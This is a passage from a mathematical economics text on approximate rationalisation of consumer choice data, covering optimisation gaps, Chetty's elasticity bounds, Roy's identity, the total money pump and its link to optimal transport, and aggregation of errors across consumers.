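The gap is the utility, measured in money, that the agent loses by choosing $x$ at prices $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $x$ is optimal. We call a choice $\varepsilon$-optimal if its gap is at most $\varepsilon$. A utility function $\varepsilon$-rationalises a data set if the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ in every observation. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the exact theory.

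Adding a constant to $u$ adds the same constant to $V$, so the gap doesn't depend on the arbitrary level of utility. For a fixed bundle, the gap is also a convex function of prices. If the agent keeps buying the same bundle while prices move steadily away from those at which the bundle was optimal, the agent's loss grows at a rate that never falls.

Allen and Rehbeck interpret $\varepsilon$ as dollars per time period. For an agent that settles for a good enough bundle, a larger $\varepsilon$ means more bundles count as good enough.

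Allowing a small gap $\varepsilon$ between the agent's net utility and the best possible also guarantees that some bundle is acceptable whenever $V(p)$ is finite. An exactly optimal choice may not exist, because nothing limits a quasilinear agent's spending. With $u(x) = x + 1 - \frac{1}{1+x}$ and a price of 1, for instance, buying more always increases net utility, but it never reaches $V(1) = 1$. Allen and Rehbeck prove that an optimal choice exists at prices inside a region where $V$ is finite, provided that $u$ is concave, increasing and continuous. In the example, $V$ is infinite at every price below 1, so a price of 1 is on the edge of the region where $V$ is finite.

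### Near-optimal choices as approximate slopes

The observer sees $p^t$ and $x^t$ but neither $u$ nor $V$. Suppose that $x^t$ was $\varepsilon$-optimal at $p^t$. At any other prices $p$, the agent could still buy $x^t$, so

$$V(p) \ \ge\ u(x^t) - p \cdot x^t.$$

Because the gap at $p^t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, we also know that $u(x^t) \ge V(p^t) + p^t \cdot x^t - \varepsilon$. Substituting this into the first inequality gives

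$$V(p) \ \ge\ V(p^t) - x^t \cdot (p - p^t) - \varepsilon.$$

The unknown utility function has dropped out, leaving a condition on $V$ alone, with the observed bundle as a slope. If we draw a plane with slope $-x^t$ through the point $\varepsilon$ below the graph of $V$ at $p^t$, the whole graph lies on or above the plane. Convex analysts call $-x^t$ an $\varepsilon$-subgradient of $V$ at $p^t$.

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the plane touches the graph at $p^t$. If $V$ is smooth there, only one plane can do so, and demand is minus the gradient of $V$:

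$$x^t = -\nabla V(p^t).$$

With $V(p) = 1/p$, this gives $x = 1/p^2$, as before. *Social welfare and profit maximization from revealed preferences* (2017) uses this relation as a key step in its algorithms. Someone who sets prices and observes what a quasilinear buyer purchases learns the slopes of the buyer's indirect utility function without seeing the utility function itself. Several slopes fit at a kink in $V$, such as the one at a price of 1.5 in the shoe example, where buying nothing and buying a pair are equally good.

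The converse also holds. Suppose some function $V$ satisfies the last inequality for every observation $t$ and all prices $p$, and let $\hat u$ be its inverse transform. By the inequality, $V(p) + p \cdot x^t$ is at least $V(p^t) + p^t \cdot x^t - \varepsilon$ at all prices, so $\hat u(x^t)$ is too. For any other bundle $x$, the definition of $\hat u$ gives $\hat u(x) - p^t \cdot x \le V(p^t)$. Together these bounds imply that no bundle beats $x^t$ by more than $\varepsilon$ at prices $p^t$, so $\hat u$ $\varepsilon$-rationalises the data. Allen and Rehbeck prove both directions. Finding a utility function is therefore equivalent to finding an indirect utility function, with the same $\varepsilon$.

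The slopes also limit how perversely an agent can respond to prices. If we write the inequality once for observation $t$ at prices $p^s$ and once for observation $s$ at prices $p^t$, and add the two, the values of $V$ cancel and leave

$$(p^s - p^t) \cdot (x^s - x^t) \ \le\ 2\varepsilon.$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the law of demand, so the agent never buys more of a good when only its price rises. With errors ($\varepsilon > 0$), the quantity can rise by at most $2\varepsilon$ divided by the price increase.

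### Small losses and large errors in quantity

For $u(x) = 2\sqrt{x}$, the optimisation gap is

$$\frac{1}{p} + px - 2\sqrt{x} \ =\ \frac{(1 - p\sqrt{x})^2}{p}.$$

At a price of 1, the best choice is to buy 1 unit and spend 1. If the agent can lose up to 0.01, or one percent of that spending, then $\sqrt{x}$ can be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. So $x$ can be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.21, which is between 19 percent below and 21 percent above the best choice. Reducing the tolerance a hundredfold, to 0.0001, narrows the range of $x$ only about tenfold, to between 0.98 and 1.02.

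This happens because $u(x) - px$ is flat at its maximum. Near that point, a small change in quantity has almost no effect on utility, and the loss grows with the square of the error. Buying 1.21 units would be exactly right at a price of about 0.91, and buying 0.81 units would be exactly right at about 1.11. An agent that misjudges the price by roughly ten percent therefore loses about one percent.

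Such an agent can violate the law of demand. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent might buy 0.81 units at a price of 1 and 1.009 units at a price of 1.1. This increase of 0.199 is just below the limit of 0.2 given by the previous formula. No quasilinear utility function makes both purchases exactly optimal.

In *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (2009, journal version 2012), Chetty works out what this means for measuring how people respond to prices. People may respond too little because of adjustment costs, inattention or attachment to the status quo. Chetty assumes only that people lose, on average, at most a share $\delta$ of their spending on the good, and doesn't model each friction separately.

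The quantity of interest is the elasticity $\eta$, the percentage by which the optimal purchase falls when the price rises by one percent. Chetty's utility functions give a constant elasticity, and $2\sqrt{x}$ is the one with $\eta = 2$. Near the optimum $x^*$, the loss as a share of spending is approximately $(\log x - \log x^*)^2 / 2\eta$, so

$$|\log x - \log x^*| \ \le\ \sqrt{2\eta\delta}.$$

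With $\eta = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 0.2, which allows purchases from about 0.82 to 1.22, close to the exact range above. With $\eta = 1$, the right-hand side is 0.14. The range is narrower when demand is less responsive because the underlying utility function is more sharply curved, so the same departure from the optimum loses more utility.

To estimate $\eta$, an economist compares purchases before and after a price change. People may have been buying too little before a price rise and too much after it, or the reverse, so the observed elasticity can differ from the true one by as much as $2\sqrt{2\eta\delta}$ divided by the change in the log price. Suppose the observed elasticity is 0.2 and $\delta$ is one percent. The true elasticity could then be more than 2 if the price changed by 20 percent, but at most 0.85 if it changed by 40 percent. An economist can therefore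 learn more about preferences from a few large price changes than from many small ones, however precisely the response to each is measured.

In the extreme case, a study finds no response to a price change. For an agent that started at its optimum, ignoring the change causes a loss of about $\frac{1}{2}\eta(\Delta \log p)^2$ of its spending. Chetty shows that the observed response can be zero as long as this loss is no more than $4\delta$. The factor of 4 arises because people can be off by the full allowance in opposite directions before and after the change, which doubles the distance and quadruples the loss.

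Chetty applied the bounds to labour supply, where studies had reported very different responses to taxes. Ignoring the tax changes in those studies would typically have cost workers less than one percent of their earnings. Frictions worth half a percent of net earnings were enough to reconcile fifteen estimates of how much employed people adjust their hours or taxable income, and with frictions of that size the estimates implied an elasticity of 0.33. Chetty warns that the bounds are valid only if the model is correct apart from the frictions, so the model could still be wrong even though the fifteen estimates can be reconciled.

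When an agent can only buy a good or not buy it, the loss from the wrong choice is proportional to the difference between the good's value and its price. For example, buying a good worth 0.95 at a price of 1 loses 0.05. Only people who are almost indifferent can therefore choose wrongly and lose little, whereas with a divisible good, utility is nearly flat around the best quantity. With an elasticity of 1 and $\delta$ at one percent, Chetty finds that the share of people who buy can be off by only about one percent, compared with 14 percent for the quantity of a divisible good.

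The levels of $u$ and $V$ are uncertain by about the size of the loss, but the slopes of $V$, which are the quantities an optimal agent would buy, are uncertain by its square root. A fitted utility function can therefore give quite accurate values for bundles and still predict purchases badly. An observer who sees a purchase far from the predicted one also learns little about whether the mistake caused a large loss.

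### The budget model

In the budget model, prices matter only relative to the amount the agent has to spend. We can therefore divide each price vector by the agent's spending and set the budget to 1. The first observation in data set A, with prices (1, 2) and spending of 5, becomes prices (0.2, 0.4) and spending of 1. The dual transform and its inverse are now

$$v(p) = \max_{x}\ \{u(x) : p \cdot x \le 1\}, \qquad u(x) = \min_{p}\ \{v(p) : p \cdot x \le 1\}.$$

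Eberhard, Ralph and Crouzeix (2012), in *A Constructive Proof of the Existence of a Utility in Revealed Preference*, credit Diewert with the first proof of the second formula, in 1974. The reasoning resembles the quasilinear case. If the agent can afford $x$ at prices $p$, then $v(p)$ is at least $u(x)$, with equality if $x$ is the best it can afford. An opponent who set prices to make the agent as badly off as possible, but had to leave $x$ affordable, would look for prices at which the agent can do no better than $x$.

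It follows directly that $v$ never rises when prices rise, and that it is quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two price vectors is never better for the agent than the better of the two. This is because if the agent can afford a bundle at the average of two price vectors, the bundle's costs at those two vectors average at most 1, so the agent can afford it at at least one of them.

*Generalized Convexity in Economics* (Martínez-Legaz, 2008) gives exact conditions for the inverse to return $u$. The utility function must be nondecreasing and evenly quasiconcave, and it must satisfy a technical condition at bundles that lack some good. "Evenly quasiconcave" means that the set of bundles with at least a given utility is an intersection of open half-spaces, as every open or closed convex set is. A continuous utility function only has to be nondecreasing and quasiconcave. If $u$ doesn't meet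 the conditions, the inverse returns the smallest function that meets them and is nowhere below $u$. Correspondingly, $v$ must be nonincreasing and evenly quasiconvex, and it must satisfy a matching technical condition.

Quasiconcavity is weaker than the concavity that the quasilinear model requires, and unlike concavity, it is preserved by any increasing transformation of utility. No concave function rationalises all the choices of Reny's agent with utility $x_2 + \sqrt{x_1 + x_2^2}$, but the budget inverse recovers this utility function exactly because it is continuous, increasing and quasiconcave.

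*Yquilibrium* (Goeree, 2023) gives an example where the conditions fail. Good 1 is an opera ticket and good 2 a theatre ticket for the same evening, and the agent's utility is $\max\{x_1, x_2\}$. With a budget of 1, the agent spends it all on the cheaper ticket, so $v(p) = 1/\min\{p_1, p_2\}$. To make the agent as badly off as possible while keeping the bundle $(x_1, x_2)$ affordable, the opponent sets both prices to $1/(x_1 + x_2)$, and the inverse returns $x_1 + x_2$. The recovered utility therefore counts both tickets when the agent has one of each, although the agent can use only one. As with the single shoe, the error matters only if the agent sometimes buys such a bundle by mistake.

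Goeree also reports Crouzeix's 1983 result that the utility function is differentiable exactly when the minimisation over prices has a single solution for each bundle. If an indifference curve has a kink, the agent chooses the bundle at the kink at many price vectors, and all of them solve the minimisation.

### Roy's identity

In the quasilinear model, demand is minus the gradient of $V$. The budget model has a similar rule, Roy's identity. Suppose $x$ is optimal at prices $p$ and the agent spends its whole budget. Then $p$ solves the minimisation in the inverse formula, because at any other prices that leave $x$ affordable the agent can do at least as well. If $v$ is differentiable, the solution must satisfy

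$$\nabla v(p) + \lambda x = 0$$

for some multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. Multiplying by $p$ and using $p \cdot x = 1$ gives $\lambda = -\nabla v(p) \cdot p$. As long as the gradient is not zero, we can solve for the bundle:

$$x = \frac{\nabla v(p)}{\nabla v(p) \cdot p}.$$

The multiplier is the marginal utility of money. It also appears in Afriat's inequalities, and the quasilinear model sets it to 1. The division removes the units of utility, as it should in an ordinal model, because replacing $v$ with its logarithm or its cube changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

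For $u = \sqrt{x_1x_2}$, the agent spends half its budget on each good and buys $1/(2p_1)$ and $1/(2p_2)$, so

$$v(p) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p_1p_2}}.$$

To recover the utility function, we minimise $v$ over prices with $p_1x_1 + p_2x_2 \le 1$. The solution is $p_1 = 1/(2x_1)$ and $p_2 = 1/(2x_2)$, and putting these prices into $v$ gives $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ again. For Roy's identity, the gradient of $v$ has entries $-v/(2p_1)$ and $-v/(2p_2)$, and its inner product with $p$ is $-v$. Dividing the gradient by this inner product gives the same purchases as before.

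The quasilinear transform of the same utility function takes only two values. Doubling a bundle doubles both its utility and its cost, so the agent wants either nothing or as much as possible, and $V(p)$ is 0 when $p_1p_2 \ge 1/4$ and infinite otherwise. The inverse still recovers $u$, because the minimum cost of a bundle over all prices with $p_1p_2 \ge 1/4$ is exactly $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$. The boundary of the region where $V$ is finite therefore determines $u$.

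When $v$ has kinks, Eberhard and colleagues replace the gradient with a geometric rule. The price vectors $p'$ that are no better for the agent than $p$, meaning $v(p') \le v(p)$, form a convex set with $p$ on its edge. The optimal bundles at $p$ are the vectors that point perpendicularly inwards from the edge at $p$, scaled so that they cost 1. The observer can therefore infer from each purchase which way an indifference curve through the observed prices runs. An earlier paper, *Some new approximation results for utilities in revealed preference theory* (Eberhard, Schreider and colleagues, 2009), uses this information to fit $v$ directly. It swaps prices and bundles in Afriat's inequalities, and the resulting inequalities have a solution exactly when the data satisfy GARP.

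In *Fisher Meets Lindahl*, Tao and Zheng (2025) take the exchange further by treating $1/v$ as a utility function, with quantities in place of prices. For $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$, this gives $2\sqrt{x_1x_2}$. For perfect substitutes, with utility $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$, it gives $\min\{x_1/a_1,\ x_2/a_2\}$, the utility of an agent that needs the goods in fixed proportions. They use this to turn equilibria in markets for public goods, where everyone consumes the same bundle but prices differ by person, into equilibria in ordinary markets, where everyone faces the same prices and chooses their own bundle.

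Mistakes are harder to measure in the budget model. The difference $v(p) - u(x)$ is still zero exactly when the choice is optimal, but its size has no meaning because utility is ordinal. We have to measure the loss differently, for instance as wasted budget. At prices (0.5, 0.5), an agent with utility $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ and a budget of 1 should buy (1, 1). If it buys (1.2, 0.8) instead, it could have reached the same utility with 98 percent of its budget, so an error of 20 percent in the quantities again wastes only 2 percent of the money.

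### Preferences over prices

Indirect utility ranks price vectors just as utility ranks bundles, so choices can also reveal preferences between prices. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a shopper who buys fresh produce and pizza. On the first trip, the prices are (1, 1) and the shopper buys (3, 1). On the second, the prices are (2, 1) and the shopper buys (1, 4).

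The budget model doesn't determine on which trip the shopper was better off. The shopper spent 4 on the first trip, when the second bundle would have cost 5, and 6 on the second trip, when the first bundle would have cost 7. Neither bundle was affordable on what the shopper spent on the other, so neither is revealed preferred. Yet nobody would choose the second store over the first, because produce costs more there and pizza costs the same.

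Deb and colleagues therefore compare prices directly. If the bundle the agent bought at prices $p'$ would have cost less at prices $p$, the agent reveals that it prefers $p$ to $p'$, because at $p$ it could buy the same bundle and keep the difference. In the example, the second bundle cost 6 and would have cost 5 on the first trip. The argument holds only if the agent has a use for leftover money, as it does when the data cover only some of its purchases.

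The table of costs for data set B has a row for each price vector and a column for each bundle. In such a table, GARP compares entries in the same row, while the price comparison uses entries in the same column. Deb and colleagues prove that the revealed preferences over prices contain no cycle with a strict preference if and only if the agent could be maximising some function $U(x, -e)$, strictly increasing in both arguments, where $e$ is its spending. The quasilinear model is the special case $u(x) - e$.

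Data set B has no such cycle. Its first price vector is revealed preferred to the third, and the third to the second. It also satisfies GARP but fails the quasilinear test, so an agent can pass both weaker tests without being quasilinear. Data set A does have such a price cycle, because each of its bundles would have been cheaper at the other prices.

GARP ignores the overall level of prices, so it still works if the agent inherits a fortune between observations. Price comparisons do not work in that case because the agent's trade-off between goods and money may have changed. Like the quasilinear model, price comparisons suit groceries bought over a short period better than experiments with fixed budgets. Deb and colleagues found support for the price-comparison model in household spending data from Canada and the United Kingdom.

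If an agent makes mistakes, we can use the quasilinear model to calculate how large a saving must be to guarantee that the agent was better off. Suppose that the produce and pizza shopper is quasilinear and came within $\varepsilon$ dollars of the best choice on both trips. Buying the second bundle on the first trip would have left the shopper one dollar better off than on the second trip, and the actual purchase on the first trip was at most $\varepsilon$ dollars worse than that. The shopper was therefore better off on the first trip by at least $1 - \varepsilon$ dollars. If $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, the lower prices don't guarantee that the shopper was better off.

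## Measuring error in money and solving for utility

Calculating an optimisation gap requires a utility function, which the observer doesn't have. We therefore search all utility functions for one that makes the gaps as small as possible. In the quasilinear model the gaps are amounts of money, and a computer can carry out this search exactly. The search gives a measure of the agent's error and a utility function that attains it.

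### One allowance for every purchase

Allen and Rehbeck give every observation the same allowance for error, $\varepsilon$. They prove that for any data set and any $\varepsilon \ge 0$, the following statements are equivalent:

1. Some utility function $\varepsilon$-rationalises the data.
2. There are numbers $u_1, \dots, u_T$ such that, for all $r$ and $s$,
$$u_s \ \le\ u_r + p^r \cdot (x^s - x^r) + \varepsilon.$$
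3. No cycle of observations has an average saving above $\varepsilon$.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function $\varepsilon$-rationalises the data.

Statement 2 is the quasilinear test with $\varepsilon$ added on the right. In statement 3, a cycle is a list of observations $t_1, \dots, t_M$ that returns to its start, so that $t_{M+1} = t_1$. Write $g_{rs} = p^r \cdot (x^r - x^s)$ for what the agent would have saved in observation $r$ by buying $x^s$. If in each observation of the cycle it had bought the bundle it actually bought in the next one, its average saving would have been

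$$\frac{g_{t_1t_2} + g_{t_2t_3} + \dots + g_{t_Mt_1}}{M}.$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, no cycle may save anything, which is cyclical monotonicity.

The proof starts from a utility function $u$ that $\varepsilon$-rationalises the data. Let $u_t = u(x^t)$. In observation $r$ the agent could have bought $x^s$, and its choice $x^r$ came within $\varepsilon$ of the best net utility, so $u_r - p^r \cdot x^r + \varepsilon \ge u_s - p^r \cdot x^s$. Rearranging gives statement 2.

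Now write that inequality for every step of a cycle, with $r = t_m$ and $s = t_{m+1}$, and add up. Each utility number appears once on each side, so they all cancel and leave

$$0 \ \le\ M\varepsilon - \left(g_{t_1t_2} + g_{t_2t_3} + \dots + g_{t_Mt_1}\right).$$

Dividing by $M$ gives statement 3.

To derive statement 2 from statement 3, we reuse the towns and roads from the exact test and make every road longer by $\varepsilon$. A round trip of $M$ roads becomes $M\varepsilon$ longer, so by statement 3 no round trip has negative length. Shortest routes therefore exist, and their lengths from a fixed starting town satisfy statement 2.

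That leaves the utility function itself, which is

$$u(x) = \min_t \left\{ u_t + p^t \cdot (x - x^t) + \varepsilon \right\}.$$

By the inequalities, no term is below $u_s$ at the bundle $x^s$, so $u(x^s) \ge u_s$. The term for observation $t$ also limits the utility of every bundle $x$:

$$u(x) - p^t \cdot x \ \le\ u_t - p^t \cdot x^t + \varepsilon \ \le\ u(x^t) - p^t \cdot x^t + \varepsilon.$$

So no bundle is better than $x^t$ by more than $\varepsilon$ at prices $p^t$. As in Afriat's construction, $u$ is continuous, concave and strictly increasing, which gives statement 4.

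If we set every $u_t$ to zero, statement 2 holds whenever $\varepsilon$ is at least the largest amount the agent ever spent. Every data set therefore has a minimal error $\varepsilon^*$, the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which some utility function $\varepsilon$-rationalises it. This minimal error is zero exactly when the data pass the quasilinear test.

### Finding the minimal error

Statement 2 contains only prices, purchases and unknown numbers, so we can find $\varepsilon^*$ by solving

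$$\min_{\varepsilon,\,u_1,\dots,u_T}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_s \le u_r + p^r \cdot (x^s - x^r) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } r, s, \quad \varepsilon \ge 0.$$

This is a linear programme, meaning that we minimise a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly. The number of goods hardly affects the solving time, because goods enter only through the table of costs. With 26 observations there are 650 inequalities between different observations, whereas testing statement 3 directly would mean checking more than $10^{25}$ cycles.

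Linear programming duality also explains why the two routes must give the same answer. Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value, in which each inequality of the first receives a weight. Here the weights must add up to 1, and the weight entering each observation must equal the weight leaving it. Such weights describe a mixture of cycles, and the dual maximises the average saving over these mixtures. No mixture has a larger average saving than its best cycle, so $\varepsilon^*$ is the largest average saving on any cycle, or zero if no cycle saves anything.

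In data set A, where each purchase cost 1 more than the other bundle, the only cycle saves 2 over two observations. So $\varepsilon^* = 1$. We can also see this from $d = u(1,2) - u(2,1)$, the extra money that the first bundle is worth to the agent. Observation 1 used to require $d \ge 1$ and now requires only $d \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. Observation 2 requires $d \le \varepsilon - 1$. The smallest allowance that reconciles them is 1, and $d$ must then be 0. If we set both utility numbers to 4, the formula gives

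$$u(x) = \min\{\, x_1 + 2x_2,\ \ 2x_1 + x_2 \,\}.$$

At prices (1, 2), an agent with this utility function can at best break even, for instance by buying (2, 1), which is worth 4 and costs 4. It bought (1, 2) instead, which is also worth 4 but costs 5, so it lost 1.

The version of data set A with prices (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) has $\varepsilon^* = 0.01$. Unlike the exact test, the minimal error distinguishes an agent that is off by a cent from one that is off by a dollar, and computing it gives us a utility function in either case.

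### Separate errors and the total money pump

A common allowance has to cover the worst cycle, so one bad pair among a thousand good observations determines $\varepsilon^*$. The obvious alternative is to give each observation its own error and minimise the total:

$$\min\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_s \le u_t + p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t) + \varepsilon_t \ \text{ for all } s, t, \quad \varepsilon_t \ge 0.$$

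Allen and Rehbeck include this version as an extension. It is also a linear programme, and its optimal value is the least utility, measured in money, that a quasilinear agent can have wasted over the whole data set.

Lanier and colleagues connect this number to something that involves no utility function at all. Imagine a trader who knows in advance what the agent will buy. In each observation $t$, the trader sells the agent its bundle $x^t$ and buys some other bundle from the agent's list, using each bundle on the list exactly once. The trader's stock of goods is the same at the end as at the start, and any profit is the agent's loss. The total money pump is the most that such a trader could earn:

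$$\max_{\sigma}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} p^t \cdot (x^t - x^{\sigma(t)}),$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all reorderings of the $T$ observations. In data set A, the trader sells (1, 2) for 5 and buys (2, 1) for 4, then does the reverse at the second prices, and earns 2 altogether.

A real trader is unlikely to have such foresight or be able to owe goods from one date to the next, so the pump is better understood as a measurement than as a danger the agent faces. Earlier money-pump measures were based on particular trading cycles and included only those that violate GARP. The total pump includes every profitable exchange, so it is at least as large as any of those measures.

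Lanier and colleagues consider a further measure, based on Browning's agent with a single budget for all the observations. Fix a utility function, and find the lowest total spending that would have given the agent the same sum of utilities as its actual purchases. The rest of what it spent is its additive cost inefficiency. Since the utility function is unknown, we again take the smallest value over all utility functions. Their theorem is that, for every data set,

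$$\text{total money pump} \ =\ \text{least wasted quasilinear utility} \ =\ \text{least additive cost inefficiency}.$$

One half of the first equality is easy. Take any utility function $u$ and any reordering $\sigma$. In observation $t$ the agent could have bought $x^{\sigma(t)}$, so its optimisation gap is at least

$$\left[u(x^{\sigma(t)}) - p^t \cdot x^{\sigma(t)}\right] - \left[u(x^t) - p^t \cdot x^t\right].$$

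When we add this up over all the observations, the utilities cancel because a reordering uses the same bundles, and only the trader's profit remains. So the agent wastes at least as much as any trader could earn, whatever the agent's utility function is.

For the other half, we need a utility function under which the agent's total waste is at most the pump, which we can construct from the trader's purchases. Let $\sigma$ be the most profitable reordering, so that the trader buys $x^{\sigma(t)}$ at prices $p^t$. These purchases satisfy cyclical monotonicity, since otherwise the trader could reorder them again and earn more. By the exact theory, some concave and strictly increasing $u$ therefore makes them all optimal. Under this $u$, the best net utility available at prices $p^t$ is exactly $u(x^{\sigma(t)}) - p^t \cdot x^{\sigma(t)}$, so the bound in the last display holds with equality and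 the agent's total waste equals the pump.

For any $u$, the cost inefficiency is at least the pump and at most the wasted utility. The lower bound holds because the trader's reordering gives the same sum of utilities as the agent's purchases and costs less by the trader's profit. The upper bound holds because a plan that gives the same sum of utilities for less money raises total net utility by the amount saved, and the best possible net utility is at least that high. The utility function built from the trader's purchases makes the wasted utility equal to the pump, so all three minimums are equal.

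The equality does not extend to the utility functions themselves. Multiplying $u$ by a positive number leaves the additive cost inefficiency unchanged, because the same spending plans still give the agent the same sum of utilities as its purchases, but wasted quasilinear utility depends on the scale. If we double the function found for data set A, a quasilinear agent would want to buy without limit at the observed prices, so its waste would be infinite. The additive model therefore determines the relative sizes of utility differences but not their value in money.

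In the proof, Lanier and colleagues also show that a utility function minimises total waste if and only if it exactly rationalises the trader's reordered data. So to recover a utility function from imperfect choices, we can put the bundles into the cheapest order and then apply the exact method as if the agent had made no mistakes. This treats the agent as one that optimises perfectly but mixes up the prices of different observations, which is one way the errors in data set A could have arisen.

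### The same problem as optimal transport

Reordering the bundles is a special case of optimal transport, the well-studied problem of moving things from given sources to given destinations at the lowest total cost. Lanier and colleagues borrow an illustration from the mathematician Cédric Villani, in which a planner matches bakeries with the cafés they supply. Here the price vectors are the bakeries, the bundles are the cafés, and matching $p^t$ with $x^s$ costs $p^t \cdot x^s$.

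The dual of this problem has a well-known interpretation. Suppose a haulage firm offers to buy the bread at bakery $t$ for $V_t$ and sell it at café $s$ for $u_s$. The bakeries and cafés will accept only if the firm's margin is never larger than the cost of moving the bread themselves, so the firm must set its prices so that

$$u_s - V_t \ \le\ p^t \cdot x^s \quad \text{for all } s, t.$$

By the Kantorovich duality theorem, the most the firm can earn, $\sum_t u_t - \sum_t V_t$, is exactly the cost of the cheapest matching.

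The firm's constraint is the inequality $u(x) \le V(p) + p \cdot x$ that links utility to indirect utility. The two dual variables of the transport problem are therefore $u$ and $V$, one attached to the bundles and the other to the prices. The equality of waste and pump follows at once. The agent's total waste is the sum of its optimisation gaps,

$$\sum_t \left[ V(p^t) + p^t \cdot x^t - u(x^t) \right] \ =\ \text{total spending} - \left( \sum_t u(x^t) - \sum_t V(p^t) \right).$$

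The waste is smallest when the last bracket is largest, and the bracket's maximum is the cost of the cheapest matching. The smallest waste therefore equals the pump, which is what the agent spent minus the lowest cost of the same bundles.

In data set A the agent spent 10, and the cheapest matching costs 8. Under the utility function above, each bundle is worth 4 and indirect utility is zero at each price vector, so the firm earns $4 + 4 - 0 = 8$.

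The connection to optimal transport makes it unnecessary to check all $T!$ possible reorderings, because known algorithms can solve the problem of matching $T$ sources with $T$ destinations using on the order of $T^3$ steps. Optimal transport also works with continuous distributions of prices and bundles, which Lanier and colleagues need for their results on what happens as the number of observations grows.

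### A data set with one good

The third example, data set C, has a single good, so the cheapest order is easy to see. The agent bought 1 unit at a price of 3, then 3 units at a price of 2, then 2 units at a price of 1. The table shows what each quantity would have cost at each price, with actual spending in bold.

| Price | Cost of 1 unit | Cost of 3 units | Cost of 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **3** | 9 | 6 |
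| 2 | 2 | **6** | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | **2** |

The mistake is in the last two purchases, where the agent bought less even though the price fell. It does not show up in the budget model, because an agent that spends its whole budget on the only good available cannot choose badly.

With one good, total spending is lowest when the highest price is paired with the smallest quantity, the next highest with the next smallest, and so on. Here, buying 1, 2 and 3 units at prices 3, 2 and 1 would cost $3 + 4 + 3 = 10$. The agent spent 11, so the total money pump is 1. The cycle between the second and third observations saves this 1, or 0.5 per observation. No other cycle saves anything, so $\varepsilon^* = 0.5$.

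To find a utility function, we apply the exact method to the reordered purchases. A buyer who takes 1 unit at a price of 3 and 2 units at a price of 2 values the second unit at something between 2 and 3. Similarly, the third unit is worth between 1 and 2. One function that fits is

$$u(x) = \min\{\, 3x,\ \ 2x + 1.5,\ \ x + 4 \,\},$$

which gives 1, 2 and 3 units utilities of 3, 5.5 and 7. Under this function the first purchase was optimal. At a price of 2, the agent's 3 units left it with $7 - 6 = 1$ when 2 units would have left it with 1.5. At a price of 1, its 2 units left it with 3.5 when 3 units would have left it with 4. It lost 0.5 each time, so this function attains both the smallest common allowance and the smallest total.

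### How the choice of loss changes the recovered preference

The common allowance and the sum of separate errors usually select different utility functions. In data set A, the common allowance forces $d = 0$, which means the agent is indifferent between its two bundles. The sum allows any $d$ between $-1$ and $1$, because the agent loses $1 - d$ in the first observation and $1 + d$ in the second, which add up to 2. At $d = 1$, the first purchase was optimal and the second was a mistake costing 2. At $d = -1$, the reverse holds. The purchases are the same in each case, so an observer who reports that the agent is indifferent does so because they decided to divide the error equally between the two observations.

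Either the common allowance or minimising the total can permit the wider range of values. In data set C, the common allowance fixes the value of the third unit at exactly 1.5, whereas minimising the total permits anything from 1 to 2. For the second unit, the common allowance permits values from 2 to 3.5, and minimising the total permits only 2 to 3. The common allowance permits the wider range here because it allows an unnecessary error of 0.5 on the first purchase.

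Repeated observations make the conflict sharper. Suppose the agent in data set A faced prices (1, 2) nine times and bought (1, 2) each time, then faced prices (2, 1) once and bought (2, 1). The largest average saving on a cycle is still 1, so minimising the common allowance again makes the agent indifferent between the two bundles, with an error of 1 on all ten occasions. The total error for a given $d$ is $9(1 - d) + (1 + d) = 10 - 8d$, which falls until $d$ reaches 1. Minimising the total therefore makes the nine purchases optimal and treats the tenth as a mistake costing 2, so no utility function minimises both the common allowance and the total error.

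I find the second account of those ten purchases more believable, but it depends on an assumption about how agents make mistakes. The common allowance suits an agent that takes the first bundle within a fixed distance of the best, since such an agent could easily lose 1 every time. If the agent usually optimises and only occasionally makes a mistake, the total is more suitable.

The two measures constrain each other. The worst cycle contains at least two observations, and the trader can earn that cycle's whole saving while leaving all other bundles in place, so the pump is at least $2\varepsilon^*$. Giving every observation an error of $\varepsilon^*$ is always feasible, so the pump is at most $T\varepsilon^*$. With many observations these bounds are far apart, and $\varepsilon^*$ may be a poor measure of how much the agent wasted overall.

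### Averaging over many consumers

Economists often care less about one shopper than about a market, and approximate quasilinear behaviour has a convenient property there. Suppose that $n$ consumers face the same prices, and consumer $i$ has minimal error $\varepsilon^{i*}$. Write statement 2 for each consumer and average the inequalities. The utility numbers, the quantities and the errors all average, because each enters linearly, and the result is statement 2 for the average purchases. Allen and Rehbeck conclude that the minimal error of the average consumer is at most the average of the individual minimal errors:

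$$\varepsilon^* \ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon^{i*}.$$

W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that if every consumer optimises exactly, so does the average consumer. This does not hold in the budget model, where consumers who each satisfy GARP can have average purchases that violate it, because their incomes affect their demands in different ways.

The two sides of the inequality can differ widely. In an example with one good, a first consumer buys 2 units at a price of 1 and 6 units at a price of 2, and so has a minimal error of 2. A second consumer buys 6 units at a price of 1 and 2 units at a price of 2, which is consistent. Their average purchase is 4 units at both prices, which is also consistent. The average therefore shows no error, even though the first consumer's mistake still cost money. If both consumers had made the same mistake, averaging would have removed none of it.

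Whether individual errors survive in a market depends on whether people err in the same direction, and theory cannot settle whether they do. Thomas Russell and Richard Thaler suggested in 1985 that systematic errors would survive. Allen and Rehbeck found a case where they did not in *Satisficing, Aggregation, and Quasilinear Utility* (2018, published in *Quantitative Economics* in 2026).

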